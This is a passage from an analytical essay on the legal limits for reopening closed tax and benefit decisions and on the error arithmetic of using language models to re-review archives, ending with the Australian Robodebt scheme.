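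The two rules conflict when the risk system flags something that an officer examined and accepted years ago. The flag fits the statutory definition of information, but it may contain only a different view of the same facts. In *Siemens Financial Services* (2023), the Bombay High Court held that the bar on a mere change of opinion still applied after the 2021 rewrite. A flag can therefore start the procedure without necessarily justifying the result. If it reveals an unreported bank deposit, the officer has a new fact to work with. If it only scores as suspicious a deduction that the earlier officer asked about and allowed, the taxpayer has a strong objection.

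The Income-tax Act 2025, in force since 1 April 2026, still allows reassessment on the ground of information from the risk management strategy. It also still gives a power to reassess, not to review, so the reasoning in *Kelvinator* should continue to apply. The 1961 act still governs earlier tax years, which a re-review of old files would cover for now.

### Social Security and Medicare: the error must be obvious

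After twelve months, the Social Security Administration (SSA) needs *good cause* to reopen a decision. The eCFR's *Good cause for reopening* defines this as new and material evidence, a clerical error in calculating benefits, or an error that the evidence already considered "clearly shows on its face". A change in how the agency interprets the law is not good cause by itself. During the first twelve months such a change can justify reopening, but SSA policy, set out in *Post Adjudicative Actions*, is to reopen on that basis only in the claimant's favor.

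A language model's conclusion about a person's health or earnings is a reading of evidence that the agency already has, not new evidence. Unless the model leads the agency to a fact from outside its records, or to a mistake in arithmetic, the agency has to show an error on the face of the evidence to reopen the decision.

That is difficult, because the Social Security Administration's *Reopenings* (2025) requires it to be "absolutely clear" that the decision was wrong on the evidence the agency held at the time. Examples include relying on another person's medical records and refusing a pension for lack of proof of age when the birth certificate was in the file. Drawing a different inference from the same evidence doesn't qualify if the first reading was reasonable. A missing note doesn't qualify either, even if staff should have written one, because poor paperwork doesn't prove that the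 result was wrong. The rule about different inferences dates from at least 1970, when the agency's claims manual used nearly the same words, as quoted in an appeals ruling on Justia.

These rules would strongly protect the woman whose 2018 award a model flagged. The agency already had her employer's letter when it decided, so the letter is not new evidence. Unused holiday could explain the later date, so the error is not absolutely clear. The agency could no longer reopen the award against her even for an obvious error, because the four-year period ended in 2022. It would have to prove fraud or similar fault.

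Someone the agency wrongly refused is in an even better position, because the agency can correct an obvious error in a refusal at any time. Under the manual, obvious errors include cases where the claimant sent in a medical report but staff never linked it to the claim, as long as the report would have changed the result. A model that searches archives for misfiled reports could therefore find many corrections that the agency still has the power to make, each based on a document that a person can check.

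Courts have some say in what counts as an obvious error. In a ruling published by FindLaw, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted that most appeals courts to consider the question include errors of law as well as fact. But it decided that the agency's Appeals Council had been wrong to find an obvious error in that case.

Other benefit systems can be less strict. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions for reopening* gives the authority four years to reopen a decision on railroad workers' benefits that was "not reasonably consistent" with the evidence on record. A second opinion is more likely to justify reopening under that wording, but it must still show that the first decision was unreasonable.

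To reopen a decision, Medicare's current regulation requires either an obvious error or new and material evidence that was not available or known when the decision was made. But Medicare pays most claims without seeing the patient's medical records, so an auditor who requests them two years later can call them new. The dispute is then about what the records prove. Audits of private Medicare Advantage plans follow separate rules.

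The good-cause rule is also hard for a hospital to enforce. In *Palomar Medical Center v. Sebelius* (2012), a contractor had reopened a paid claim and decided that the hospital should return the money. The hospital argued that the contractor lacked good cause to reopen it. A federal appeals court held that the hospital could contest the new decision on its merits but not the reopening itself. An authority might therefore act on a weak AI flag without penalty, provided it wins the later argument about the records.

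### When doctors, or models, disagree with an old award

Disability awards depend heavily on medical judgment, so the Social Security Administration (SSA) has extra rules against replacing one judgment with another. It generally cannot reverse an award on medical grounds unless the person's health has improved and they can now work. An error in the old decision can be an exception. But under the SSA's *Group I Exception* (2023), reviewers must not "substitute current judgment" for the original judgment, and they should not open an old decision intending to find a mistake.

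The manual gives the example of a person with unstable diabetes. An earlier examiner, relying on a medical consultant's opinion, found the condition severe enough for benefits. At a later review, the symptoms and laboratory results are the same, but the new examiner thinks the condition was clearly never that severe. The agency treats this as a difference of judgment, so the award stands.

Additional opinions do not necessarily justify reopening a decision. In another example from the Social Security Administration (2023), several medical consultants agree that a person with a back problem did not meet the standard when benefits were awarded. The agency still finds no error, because no substantial evidence shows that the back problem was too mild to qualify. The same reasoning should apply if five language models agree. They may have learned from much of the same text, so their agreement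 would be weaker evidence than agreement among five doctors who had each examined the patient.

The instruction not to go looking for errors is a problem for mass re-review, whose purpose is to find them. But the Social Security Administration's *Reopening and Revising a Determination or Decision* (2026) accepts "quality or other review" as a reason to question an old decision. A model's flag could probably prompt a reviewer to look at a case. An authorized part of the agency would then have to question the decision in writing before the deadline and meet the usual conditions for reopening. If an adverse correction takes more than six months after that, the agency must show that it pursued the investigation diligently. It therefore cannot safely send letters in 50,000 cases to meet the deadline and then leave the files in a queue.

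When the agency reopens an award on medical grounds and the person loses benefits as a result, it calls this an *adverse medical reopening*. On 25 September 2026 it updated its instructions on how to appeal one, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Updates Disability Appeals Rules for Adverse Medical Reopenings* (2026). Someone who was receiving benefits can have a hearing before a disability hearing officer if the agency now considers them not disabled. Someone whose disability the agency now dates from a later month cannot have this hearing and must use the ordinary appeal form. The Social Security Administration's *Instructions for Adverse Medical Reopenings and Reconsiderations of Adverse Medical Reopenings* already made this distinction in 2024.

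The agency wrote these rules for human examiners, but they would matter a good deal in a re-review with AI. Suppose a model reads a doctor's old report as showing that a man's disability began in June, not March. Neither the protection based on medical improvement nor the special hearing covers a change of starting date. The man could have to argue about three months of benefits with fewer safeguards than someone threatened with losing the whole award, even though the agency may see the change as harmless.

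People may also have little time to respond. If the original award came only after a first appeal, the 2024 instructions give the person ten days to return a form asking for a hearing or offering more evidence. Getting an appointment with the doctor who wrote the report may take longer than that. If the form isn't returned in time, the hearing officer decides on the existing file.

### When the law changes after the decision

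A model could also flag old decisions because courts now read the law differently. Kevin George joined the US Marine Corps in 1975 without disclosing that he had already had schizophrenia. The Marines discharged him after another episode, and in 1977 the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) refused him disability benefits. A regulation at the time let the VA refuse such claims without proving that military service had not worsened the condition. The statute required that proof, and the VA dropped the regulation in 2003.

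Veterans can challenge a final decision at any time for "clear and unmistakable error", and George did so in 2014. In *George v. McDonough* (2022), the US Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. The majority held that the VA had not made that kind of error by applying a regulation in force in 1977, even though the regulation later turned out to conflict with the statute. Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in dissent that the regulation had been unlawful from the start, so the VA had got the law wrong in 1977.

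Under the ruling, even if a model correctly identified thousands of refusals that rested on an unlawful regulation, almost none of the affected veterans could use that finding to reopen the old decision. They might still file a new claim with new evidence, but they could lose decades of back payments. Benefits the VA has already granted gain separate protections after ten and twenty years.

The Social Security Administration is more generous when it applied a law that the Supreme Court later found unconstitutional. If the law affected the result, the agency treats this as an obvious error, as it has for decisions that did not recognize same-sex marriages. Its lawyers must first confirm that a particular Supreme Court judgment has this effect, so a reviewer who spots such a case cannot extend the rule on their own.

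European Union law takes a middle position. Kühne & Heitz, a Dutch poultry exporter, had to repay export subsidies because the Dutch authorities decided it had put its chicken legs in the wrong customs category. The company lost its appeal in 1991. Three years later, in another case, the European Court of Justice interpreted the category in a way that supported the company. Kühne & Heitz then asked for its money back.

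In *Kühne & Heitz* (2004), the Court of Justice confirmed that EU law does not generally require authorities to reopen final decisions. However, an authority must look again at a decision if national law gives it the power to do so and four other facts line up:

- a national court of last resort had made the decision final;
- that court had misread EU law, as a later Court of Justice judgment shows;
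- it had not asked the Court of Justice for guidance;
- the person complained to the authority immediately after learning of the later judgment.

In *Kempter* (2008), the court added that member states may set reasonable time limits for such requests. A model could match old customs or tax decisions with later judgments very cheaply. But the duty to reopen comes from the later judgment, so a model's finding that a decision conflicts with EU law would not trigger it. The duty would also not cover companies that never took their case to the final court of appeal.

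Some legal scholars think the law should allow more reopening. *Reassessing Administrative Finality* (Savitz, 2024) draws on recent disability and immigration cases to argue that US courts and agencies are too reluctant to accept new evidence and changed circumstances, even where statutes allow them to. Social Security procedure gives this complaint some support. When the agency refuses to reopen a decision, its notice offers no right to appeal, and in *Califano v. Sanders* (1977) the Supreme Court held that federal courts generally cannot review the refusal unless the person raises a constitutional claim.

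Cheap AI makes this problem more pressing because claimants can use it too. A man who has a chatbot read his old file might find a report that the agency overlooked in 2011. The absence of a time limit does little to help him if the agency dismisses his request without properly considering the report.

### Fraud exceptions and guesses about intent

It is reasonable to allow a long or unlimited period for reopening a decision in cases of fraud, because people who cheat often hide the evidence and a short deadline would reward those who hide it best. But an authority that has missed its ordinary deadline has a strong incentive to describe a mistake as fraud.

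HMRC faced that incentive in *Tooth*. It had missed its chance to open an enquiry and needed the 20-year limit, so it argued that Mr Tooth's return contained a deliberate inaccuracy. His accountants had entered his loss as a partnership loss, although there was no partnership, and had made up the reference number 99999 99999 so that the form would accept the entry. If a tool checked only the numbered boxes, this would look very much like fraud.

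The tax software had blocked the correct box, and the software company had advised Mr Tooth's accountants to use another one and explain it in the free text. They did so at length, and wrote that they assumed HMRC would open an enquiry. The UK Supreme Court read the return as a whole and found no inaccuracy. It also concluded that any inaccuracy would not have been deliberate, because Mr Tooth "did his best with an intractable online form". To prove that an inaccuracy was deliberate, HMRC has to show that the taxpayer intended to mislead it, though the judges left open whether recklessness about misleading it would be enough.

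A language model would do better than a box-checking tool here, because it could read the explanation. But few taxpayers explain themselves that fully, and a model may guess at what they leave out. Suppose the woman with the disability award wrote on her form that she stopped work on 30 June, while her employer's letter gives 31 August. A model prompted to look for fraud could easily write that she "concealed two months of employment". If the agency accepts that phrase, there is no time limit on reopening a case that had been closed since 2022.

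The legal tests offer some protection. The IRS must prove tax fraud by clear and convincing evidence, which requires more than showing that fraud is likely. Social Security's test is easier to meet, because "similar fault" can cover a person who knowingly gave incorrect information without meaning to defraud anyone. The agency must consider any physical, mental, educational or language difficulties the person had at the time. Old records often contain little about these difficulties, so a model given only the records will tend to miss an innocent explanation.

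In the UK, how far back HMRC can go to correct a tax bill depends partly on whether an error is labelled careless or deliberate. Until April 2010, HMRC had 20 years to pursue negligent taxpayers as well as fraudulent ones. Parliament then cut the period for carelessness to six years but kept 20 for deliberate errors. If HMRC began to treat every careless error that a model found as deliberate, it would regain most of the power it lost. Tribunals would probably reject many of those claims, but only for taxpayers who could afford to appeal.

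In the US, filing an honest amended return after a fraudulent one does not restore the deadline for assessing tax. The taxpayers in *Badaracco v. Commissioner* (1984) had filed fraudulent returns for 1965 to 1969 and honest amended ones in 1971, according to a government brief published by the Department of Justice. They argued that the amended returns had started the usual three-year period. The Supreme Court disagreed, so the IRS could still assess tax for those years at any time.

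US courts have also disagreed about whether a tax preparer's fraud removes the time limit on assessing more tax. In *Allen v. Commissioner* (2007), a preparer had added false deductions to a truck driver's returns. The Tax Court held that the preparer's fraud removed the limit, even though the driver had not intended to evade tax. In *BASR Partnership v. United States* (2015), another federal court held that the taxpayer must have intended to evade tax. Language models are good at spotting the same invented expense in hundreds of returns from one office. Under the *Allen* approach, one dishonest preparer could leave all those clients open to reassessment indefinitely. The SSA used a related power to recheck the awards of people whose lawyer, Eric Conn, had bribed a judge.

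### When better search starts the clock earlier

Unlike a UK discovery assessment, a *discovery rule* delays the start of a limitation period until the injured party discovered the wrong, or could have discovered it with reasonable care. The UK's Limitation Act 1980 has such a rule for fraud, concealment and mistake in many civil claims. A US statute pauses the limitation period for many government claims for money while the responsible official does not know the important facts and could not reasonably have known them.

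Cheap AI changes what someone could reasonably have known. Suppose an agency has six years to recover a payment, counted from when it could reasonably have found the mistake. If finding it in 2018 would have required staff to reread the whole archive, a court might accept that the agency could not reasonably have done so. If a model could have found it cheaply in 2026, the six years might start then, even if the agency never runs the search. In that case, an agency that waited until 2033 would be too late.

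This could push authorities to search early, which would help people who want certainty, but it could also hurt people with claims of their own. A defendant might argue that a claimant who had a chatbot and a copy of her file should have noticed the mistake years ago. Courts would have to decide whether reasonable care includes using AI, and a fair answer would allow for people who can't use it or don't know what to ask. Courts should also judge past conduct by the tools that existed at the time, so a clerk's failure to find something in 2018 shouldn't become unreasonable because software later improved.

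In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), a case about civil penalties for securities fraud, the US Supreme Court refused to let the government rely on a discovery rule. It reasoned that private victims may have no cause to suspect a wrong, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission exists to look for fraud and has legal powers to do so. The court also doubted that judges could easily determine when a large agency should have known something. AI logs might make that easier, since they can record when a system read a file and what it flagged.

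UK tax law gives HMRC less reason to act quickly. After *Tooth*, it may delay acting on a discovery until the statutory limit runs out, and information it obtained from banks doesn't count as supplied by the taxpayer. Yet since 2010 HMRC has had a powerful search tool, Connect, which matches data and uses machine learning to score risks. Daly cites figures that Connect holds about 55 billion data items and is used in roughly 90 percent of HMRC's investigations.

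Daly concludes that tax authorities could manage with shorter time limits for reopening decisions. Legislators set today's limits when returns were on paper and mistakes took much longer to find. In Daly's comparison, the ordinary limit is four years in Germany and the UK, and five in the Netherlands and Slovakia. AI could also help authorities finish audits sooner, for example by applying coded rules to standard disputes about where someone is resident. The case for shorter limits is strongest for ordinary mistakes in digital records, and much weaker for hidden income that appears in no database. None of the four countries has shortened its limits in response, and in 2020 Germany extended its limit for suspected fraud.

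## How many flags are false: the arithmetic of mass re-review

Even where the law lets an authority reopen a decision, most of the flags it acts on may be false. Most old decisions are correct, so a model that wrongly flags only a small share of the correct ones will still produce many false flags.

Suppose an agency runs a model over one million closed files, and 2 percent of the decisions are wrong (the *base rate*). The model catches 90 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the correct decisions.

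| | Wrong decisions | Correct decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18,000 | 49,000 | 67,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 931,000 | 933,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The precision is 18,000 ÷ 67,000, or about 27 percent, so nearly three in four people with a flagged file had received a correct decision. If 20 percent of the decisions were wrong, the same model's precision would be 82 percent. An agency can therefore learn little about one archive from the model's precision on another.

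*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI checks on US food benefits, assumes that 80 percent of flags are real errors. If 2 percent of files contained errors, a model that caught 90 percent of them could match that figure only if it wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5 percent of correct files.

### What it is worth to read one more file

A precision of 27 percent may still be good enough if corrections are valuable and false flags do little harm. The average value of having the model read one file is:

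V = p·s·B − (1−p)·f·H − [p·s + (1−p)·f]·v − c

- p is the base rate, s the share of errors the model catches, and f the share of correct files it wrongly flags.
- B is the benefit of correcting an error, and H is the cost to a person wrongly flagged, including time and worry.
- v is the cost of a human check on one flag, and c is the cost of the machine's reading.

The table uses invented but plausible amounts: B = $2,000, H = $300, v = $100 and c = $0.50, with a base rate of 2 percent. The older files contain weaker evidence, so the model catches fewer errors and raises more false flags.

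| Per file | Recent files (s = 0.9, f = 0.05) | Older files (s = 0.7, f = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of corrections | +$36.00 | +$28.00 |
| Cost to people wrongly flagged | −$14.70 | −$29.40 |
| Human checks | −$6.70 | −$11.20 |
| Machine | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| V | +$14.10 | −$13.10 |

Across a million files, the first review gains about $14 million and the second loses about $13 million. Making the machine free would improve each result by only 50 cents a file. Once c is close to zero, whether a review is worthwhile depends on the other terms. The price of reading used to matter much more. If a person did the first reading for $50 a file with the same accuracy, even the review of recent files would lose about $35 a file.

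If we ignore the machine's cost, following up a flag is worthwhile only when precision is above (H + v) ÷ (B + H), which is about 17 percent here. Precision is 27 percent for the recent files, which is above that threshold, but only 12.5 percent for the older ones. B is easy to overstate because it is usually less than the sum that changes hands.

The formula adds H for every false flag, which assumes the agency writes to everyone the model flags. Suppose staff check the older files first and drop 80 percent of the false flags before sending any letters. The cost to people wrongly flagged then falls from $29.40 to $5.88, and V rises to about +$10. V stays positive, at about +$5, even if staff also mistakenly dismiss a fifth of the real errors. Checking the files before sending letters therefore matters far more than finding a cheaper model.

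The results of the SNAP simulation also depended on how many flagged errors staff corrected. When staff corrected 60 percent of the real errors the AI had flagged, 17 jurisdictions met their error target by reviewing flagged cases alone. When staff corrected all of them, 21 did. Better detection by the AI raised the number of jurisdictions by the same amount.

### Reading the same file five times

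Every new model gives an agency a reason to review the archive again. If each reading has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging a correct decision, that decision has a 77 percent chance (0.95⁵) of going through five readings without a flag. The other 23 percent of correct decisions, about 222,000 in the example, would be flagged at least once.

In practice, models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the models' errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item in 1,000, but they were all wrong on 51. Kohli estimates that the nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones, and five models did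 almost as well as nine.

If five readings of a file amount to roughly two independent ones, about 10 percent of correct decisions get flagged instead of 23 percent. But the same people then tend to get flagged repeatedly. In the earlier disability example, any model might wrongly flag the decision because nothing in the file explains the employer's letter.

Correlated errors also make agreement between models weaker evidence that a flag is correct. Suppose the agency follows up only when two models flag the same file. If their errors were independent, about 2,450 false flags would remain and precision would be 87 percent. With the average correlation Kohli measured, 0.39, about 20,700 would remain and precision would be 45 percent. That is still better than the 27 percent from one model, though the correlation on real case files may differ.

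Legal questions show a similar pattern. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, without internet access. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60 percent of the time on one set of benchmarks, and more accurate models did so more often. An agency that waits for a better model may therefore get fewer mistakes, but a second model could be less likely to catch those that remain.

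### How accurate models are on case files

The published tests closest to a re-review use invented cases under real rules. *InsClaimBench* (2026) used a model to write 3,780 insurance claim files based on real claim materials and policy rules. Six models then decided whether each claim was payable. They were right 74 to 80 percent of the time and did worst on medical claims. Human claims experts, who worked on a sample without seeing the reference answers, were right about 97 percent of the time.

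The best model applied individual rules correctly 95 percent of the time, but no model got every rule right in more than 37 percent of cases. An average case has about 23 rules, so even a small error rate per rule leads to at least one mistake in many cases. The experts got 94 percent of individual rules right, but their mistakes were concentrated in a few files, so they got every rule right in 92 percent of cases.

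These results are a reason to avoid the simplest form of re-review, in which a model decides each case afresh and flags any difference from the record. A model that is right 80 percent of the time would wrongly flag roughly 20 percent of correct decisions. If 2 percent of the original decisions were wrong, fewer than 8 percent of its flags would be correct. The six models did not include the strongest ones of December 2026, which may well do better. It still seems wiser to ask a model to identify a specific error and the page where it appears than to ask for a second verdict.

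AI review can also fail when documents are missing, because the system may decide the case anyway. For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wrote 250 questions about Colorado unemployment benefits and left essential facts out of 56 percent of them. Four AI systems answered 84 to 90 percent of the complete questions correctly, but on the incomplete ones they identified the need for more facts only 15 percent of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 68 percent of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact.

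Telling the models to withhold judgment when facts were missing helped, but it also made some of them too cautious. GPT 5.2's accuracy rose from 30 to 90 percent on incomplete cases but fell from 85 to 68 percent on complete ones. Afane and colleagues did better with a method that lists the legal requirements, matches each to a fact in the case, and reviews the gaps. It was right 89 percent of the time on both kinds of case. Old archives are full of gaps, so an agency would want something like this checklist before it trusted a model's flags.

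Models are much more reliable when they only have to extract what a document states. In *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026), two models recorded the outcomes of Canadian refugee decisions and disagreed once in 555 cases. Harder checks leave more for people to do. In *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025), a model verified about 7,000 fields in 200 applications. No human intervention was needed for 76 percent of the checks, which left about eight fields per application for a person to look at.

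The share of flags that are false also depends on what they are about. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that most AI systems reviewing research papers raised few clearly false flags. But a panel judged 30 percent of the stronger systems' flags about mathematics to be false in astrophysics papers and 67 percent in machine-learning papers, compared with 3 percent of flags about general issues. Benefit files contain simpler sums, which an agency can recalculate with ordinary software.

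The evidence on whether models ignore irrelevant facts is mixed. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Sympathy for the defendant swayed the judges but not the model, which followed precedent. Yet in *LLMs on Trial* (2025), altering a label such as the defendant's gender changed the models' output for about 18 percent of judicial documents. A model that applies rules strictly could also mistake a clerk's lawful leniency for an error.

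### Different answers on the same file

An AI reviewer may also flag a file on one run and not on the next. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had a model compare 50 pairs of chatbot answers ten times each, with identical inputs. The model gave the same verdict every time on 40 pairs. On the other ten, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time.

Totals can hide these unstable verdicts. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) compared two closely matched chatbots and found that 21 percent of individual verdicts changed on a rerun of the same test, while the overall score moved by about one point. If case files behave similarly, an agency could see a steady number of flags each month without noticing that the flagged people had changed.

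Switching to another company's model may change the results even more. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) had six models apply written rules to Korean customer-support conversations and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Repeated runs of the same model scored between 0.74 and 0.97, but models from different companies averaged 0.55 with rules in Korean and 0.71 with rules in English.

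Running a model several times can identify borderline cases, which a person should then check, but it won't expose a mistake the model makes every time. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), two systems each answered 30 questions about contracts twelve times. One gave the same answer every time on 24 questions, and three of those answers were wrong. The other did so on 25 questions, and four were wrong.

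### When the model can see the old outcome

A closed file normally contains the decision letter, and seeing it can bias the model. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 222 business messages that an older program had misclassified. GPT-4.1 corrected 22 percent of them when the prompt left out the earlier label and 11 percent when the prompt included it. In a re-review, this effect would lower s, and more real errors would go unnoticed.

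The effect can also create errors. When Kapetanovic and colleagues attached a wrong label to other messages, GPT-4.1 switched to it in 10 percent of the cases it had otherwise judged correctly. A warning to disregard earlier scores reduced this to 4 percent, but it did not help in a separate scoring test. An agency that tells a model "this file looks suspicious" might therefore get more false flags.

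The outcomes of similar cases can have the same effect. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested models on borderline requests for refunds, warranty repairs and tax-penalty relief. They showed each model three near-copies of the request. When they changed only the recorded outcomes of those copies from "deny" to "approve", DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate rose by 39 percentage points. Instructions not to rely on past outcomes reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

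Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded outcomes, while the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did not. Choosing Sonnet over Opus would save 32 cents a file at the batch prices given earlier, which is little compared with the cost of extra errors. Even when the outcomes were left out, the facts of the similar cases shifted the decisions of all six Claude and GPT models, so having a model read each file separately is safer.

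Hiding the old outcome from the model takes more than removing one letter, because later correspondence often mentions the award. The agency also eventually needs the outcome to see whether it was wrong. A reasonable compromise is to have the model list the relevant facts and rule checks first, then compare them with the recorded decision.

### Why the old decision cannot be the answer key

To measure s and f, an agency needs to know which decisions were right. Every file has a recorded outcome, but those outcomes are what the agency is testing. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI for allocating donor kidneys, points out that past decisions record "what was done rather than what should have been done".

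If the agency graded a model against the original decisions, a perfect reviewer would be marked wrong on 20,000 of a million files, once for each error it found, while a program that copied those decisions would score 100 percent.

Even a carefully prepared reference label can be wrong. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted a false claim and counted a flag as a false positive if the answer under review had avoided that claim. People checked 25 of these apparent false positives and confirmed none as a false alarm. In 22, the model had found a different real error.

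The better method is a *blind human sample*. The agency draws files at random from both the flagged and the unflagged group, hides the flag and the old outcome, and asks experienced staff to decide them. Suppose they review 400 flagged files and find 108 errors, and review 2,000 unflagged files and find four. Scaling up to the full groups gives:

- Real errors among the flagged files: 108 ÷ 400 × 67,000 ≈ 18,100
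- Missed errors among the unflagged files: 4 ÷ 2,000 × 933,000 ≈ 1,900
- Base rate: p ≈ 20,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 2 percent
- Share of errors caught: s ≈ 18,100 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 91 percent
- False-flag rate: f ≈ 48,900 ÷ 980,000 ≈ 5 percent

The estimate of s is imprecise because it depends on four missed errors. Allowing for chance in that number alone, s could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 97 percent, so the unflagged sample needs to be large. Skipping that sample would be worse than taking a small one. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) reports a blind human check of an AI's labels on LinkedIn records. The first 350 records contained 62 misses and eight false positives, so checking only the positive labels would have overlooked most of the errors.

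Human reviewers make mistakes too. If they are wrong 3 percent of the time, like the experts in *InsClaimBench*, they could report about 60 errors in the 2,000 unflagged files when only four are real. A second person therefore has to check every apparent error. Two blind readings of all 2,400 files, at an hour per reading, would take 4,800 hours. Checking all 67,000 flags once would take almost fourteen times as long.

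Pollack and colleagues' system acts on an uncertain estimate only when every plausible value leads to the same choice, and it leaves the remaining cases for further review. By that rule, the agency in the example above would follow up a group of flags only if the low estimate of their precision was above 17 percent.

### More detection can mean fewer corrections

Suppose the agency's staff can check 20,000 flags a year. At a precision of 27 percent, they find about 5,400 errors. The agency then makes the model more sensitive, so that it catches 99 percent of errors but wrongly flags 10 percent of correct files. Precision drops to 17 percent, and the same staff find about 3,400 errors a year.

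*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of a regulator and a company. It shows that when human review is scarce, the false-positive rate matters as much as how intensively the regulator searches.

In their model, a penalized company can also find it profitable to redesign its harmful conduct into a variant that the regulator has to detect again. If penalties are limited, the company may keep doing this indefinitely. Monitoring stops the cycle only above a certain threshold. Below it, a regulator that monitors more may catch more violations and do more work without reducing the harm. If AI makes the redesign cheaper, the threshold rises.

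This part of the model applies to people and companies that deal with an authority repeatedly, such as promoters of tax-avoidance schemes, but not to most closed files, because nobody can redesign a benefit form from 2018. An authority that rereads promoters' old filings with a slightly better tool may find many past schemes while the promoters move on to new ones.

### Searching only for overpayments

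An authority can also decide which errors to look for. If it searches only for overpayments, it will never find the people it wrongly refused, and all its false flags will count against the people in its files. It may also demand too much from someone with errors in both directions. A man who received $600 too much in 2019 and $500 too little in 2020 owes $100 on balance, but an authority that looked only for overpayments would bill him for $600.

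The formula gives a reason to search for underpayments, especially in older files, because a false flag does little harm when the person risks no debt. Lowering H from $300 to $20, with everything else unchanged, raises V for the older files from −$13 to about +$14. A weak reviewer that does more harm than good when searching for overpayments could therefore still be useful when searching for wrongful refusals.

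Such searches can be efficient. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) tested a statistical method on public census data that stood in for job applications. The method recalculated each score as if the person belonged to the favored group by sex, race and age. Reviewing the most suspicious 5 percent of decisions found 55 percent of the people whose rejection would have changed. The method detects only this kind of unfairness, so it would not find a medical report that a clerk overlooked.

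An agency has a financial incentive to look for overpayments rather than wrongful refusals, because recovering overpayments brings in money and correcting refusals costs money. If managers judge a re-review by the sum recovered, they will count a search for wrongful refusals as a loss, even though it is the most useful search of old files.

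## Benefit and health-care payments: how a flag becomes a debt

An agency that searches its files for overpayments usually wants the money back. After flagging a payment, it writes to the person and asks for proof that the amount was right. If the proof doesn't arrive, the agency finds that the person was overpaid, records a debt and collects it. At each step, someone who received the right amount can end up owing money.

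In the earlier example, a model flagged 49,000 correct decisions out of a million reviewed. Suppose the agency writes to all 49,000 people without checking the flags first, and treats missing proof as proof of an overpayment. Each person needs three old documents, such as a payslip, a bank statement and a doctor's letter, and has an 80 percent chance of being able to get each one. If those chances are independent, about 51 percent (0.8³) can produce all three. The other 24,000 or so would owe money they were entitled to keep.

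The inspector general of the US Social Security Administration (SSA) found in May 2026 that the agency often spends more pursuing certain small overpayments than it recovers, according to Empire Justice Center's *OIG Report* (2026).

Four large reviews went wrong at different steps:

| Review | Who or what raised the flag | What the other side had to supply | Where it went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
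| Robodebt, Australia | Data matching | Payslips, often years old | The agency used average income as proof of a debt |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Data matching and fixed rules | Answers to a questionnaire within ten days | The system treated silence as fraud |
| Conn cases, Kentucky | Human investigators | Medical proof from seven to ten years earlier | People could not contest the exclusion of their doctors' reports |
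| Medicare Advantage audits, US | Human auditors, with AI support planned | Patients' medical records within five months | A court struck down the rule for calculating the debt |

None of the three benefit reviews used a language model, but they are good evidence of what can happen to people after a flag.

### Robodebt: average income as proof

Australian benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office's records showed only how much an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. From 2015, under a scheme later known as Robodebt, the government's computers spread that total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

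Suppose a man had no work from July to December and correctly received a benefit of A$550 a fortnight. From January to June he earned A$2,000 a fortnight and claimed nothing. His income for the year was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, someone earning A$1,000 would receive only A$100. The computer would apply that average to the first 13 fortnights and calculate a debt of A$5,850, although he owed nothing.

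The mismatch had some value as a flag, because some people had underreported their earnings. Before Robodebt, staff investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for the missing details. Robodebt left that work to the people who had received benefits. Centrelink, the agency that paid the benefits, asked them to confirm or correct their income, usually within 21 days, and many needed payslips from years earlier to do so. Centrelink's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. If someone didn't answer or couldn't find the papers, the system generally used the average.

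Removing the staff check let the government go from sending roughly 20,000 of these income queries a year to sending about that many a week by late 2016. The government often added a 10 percent penalty, passed debts to private collectors and took money from tax refunds.

Deanna Amato, who lost a tax refund this way, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that her averaged income was not enough to show that she owed anything. The judge who approved a class-action settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

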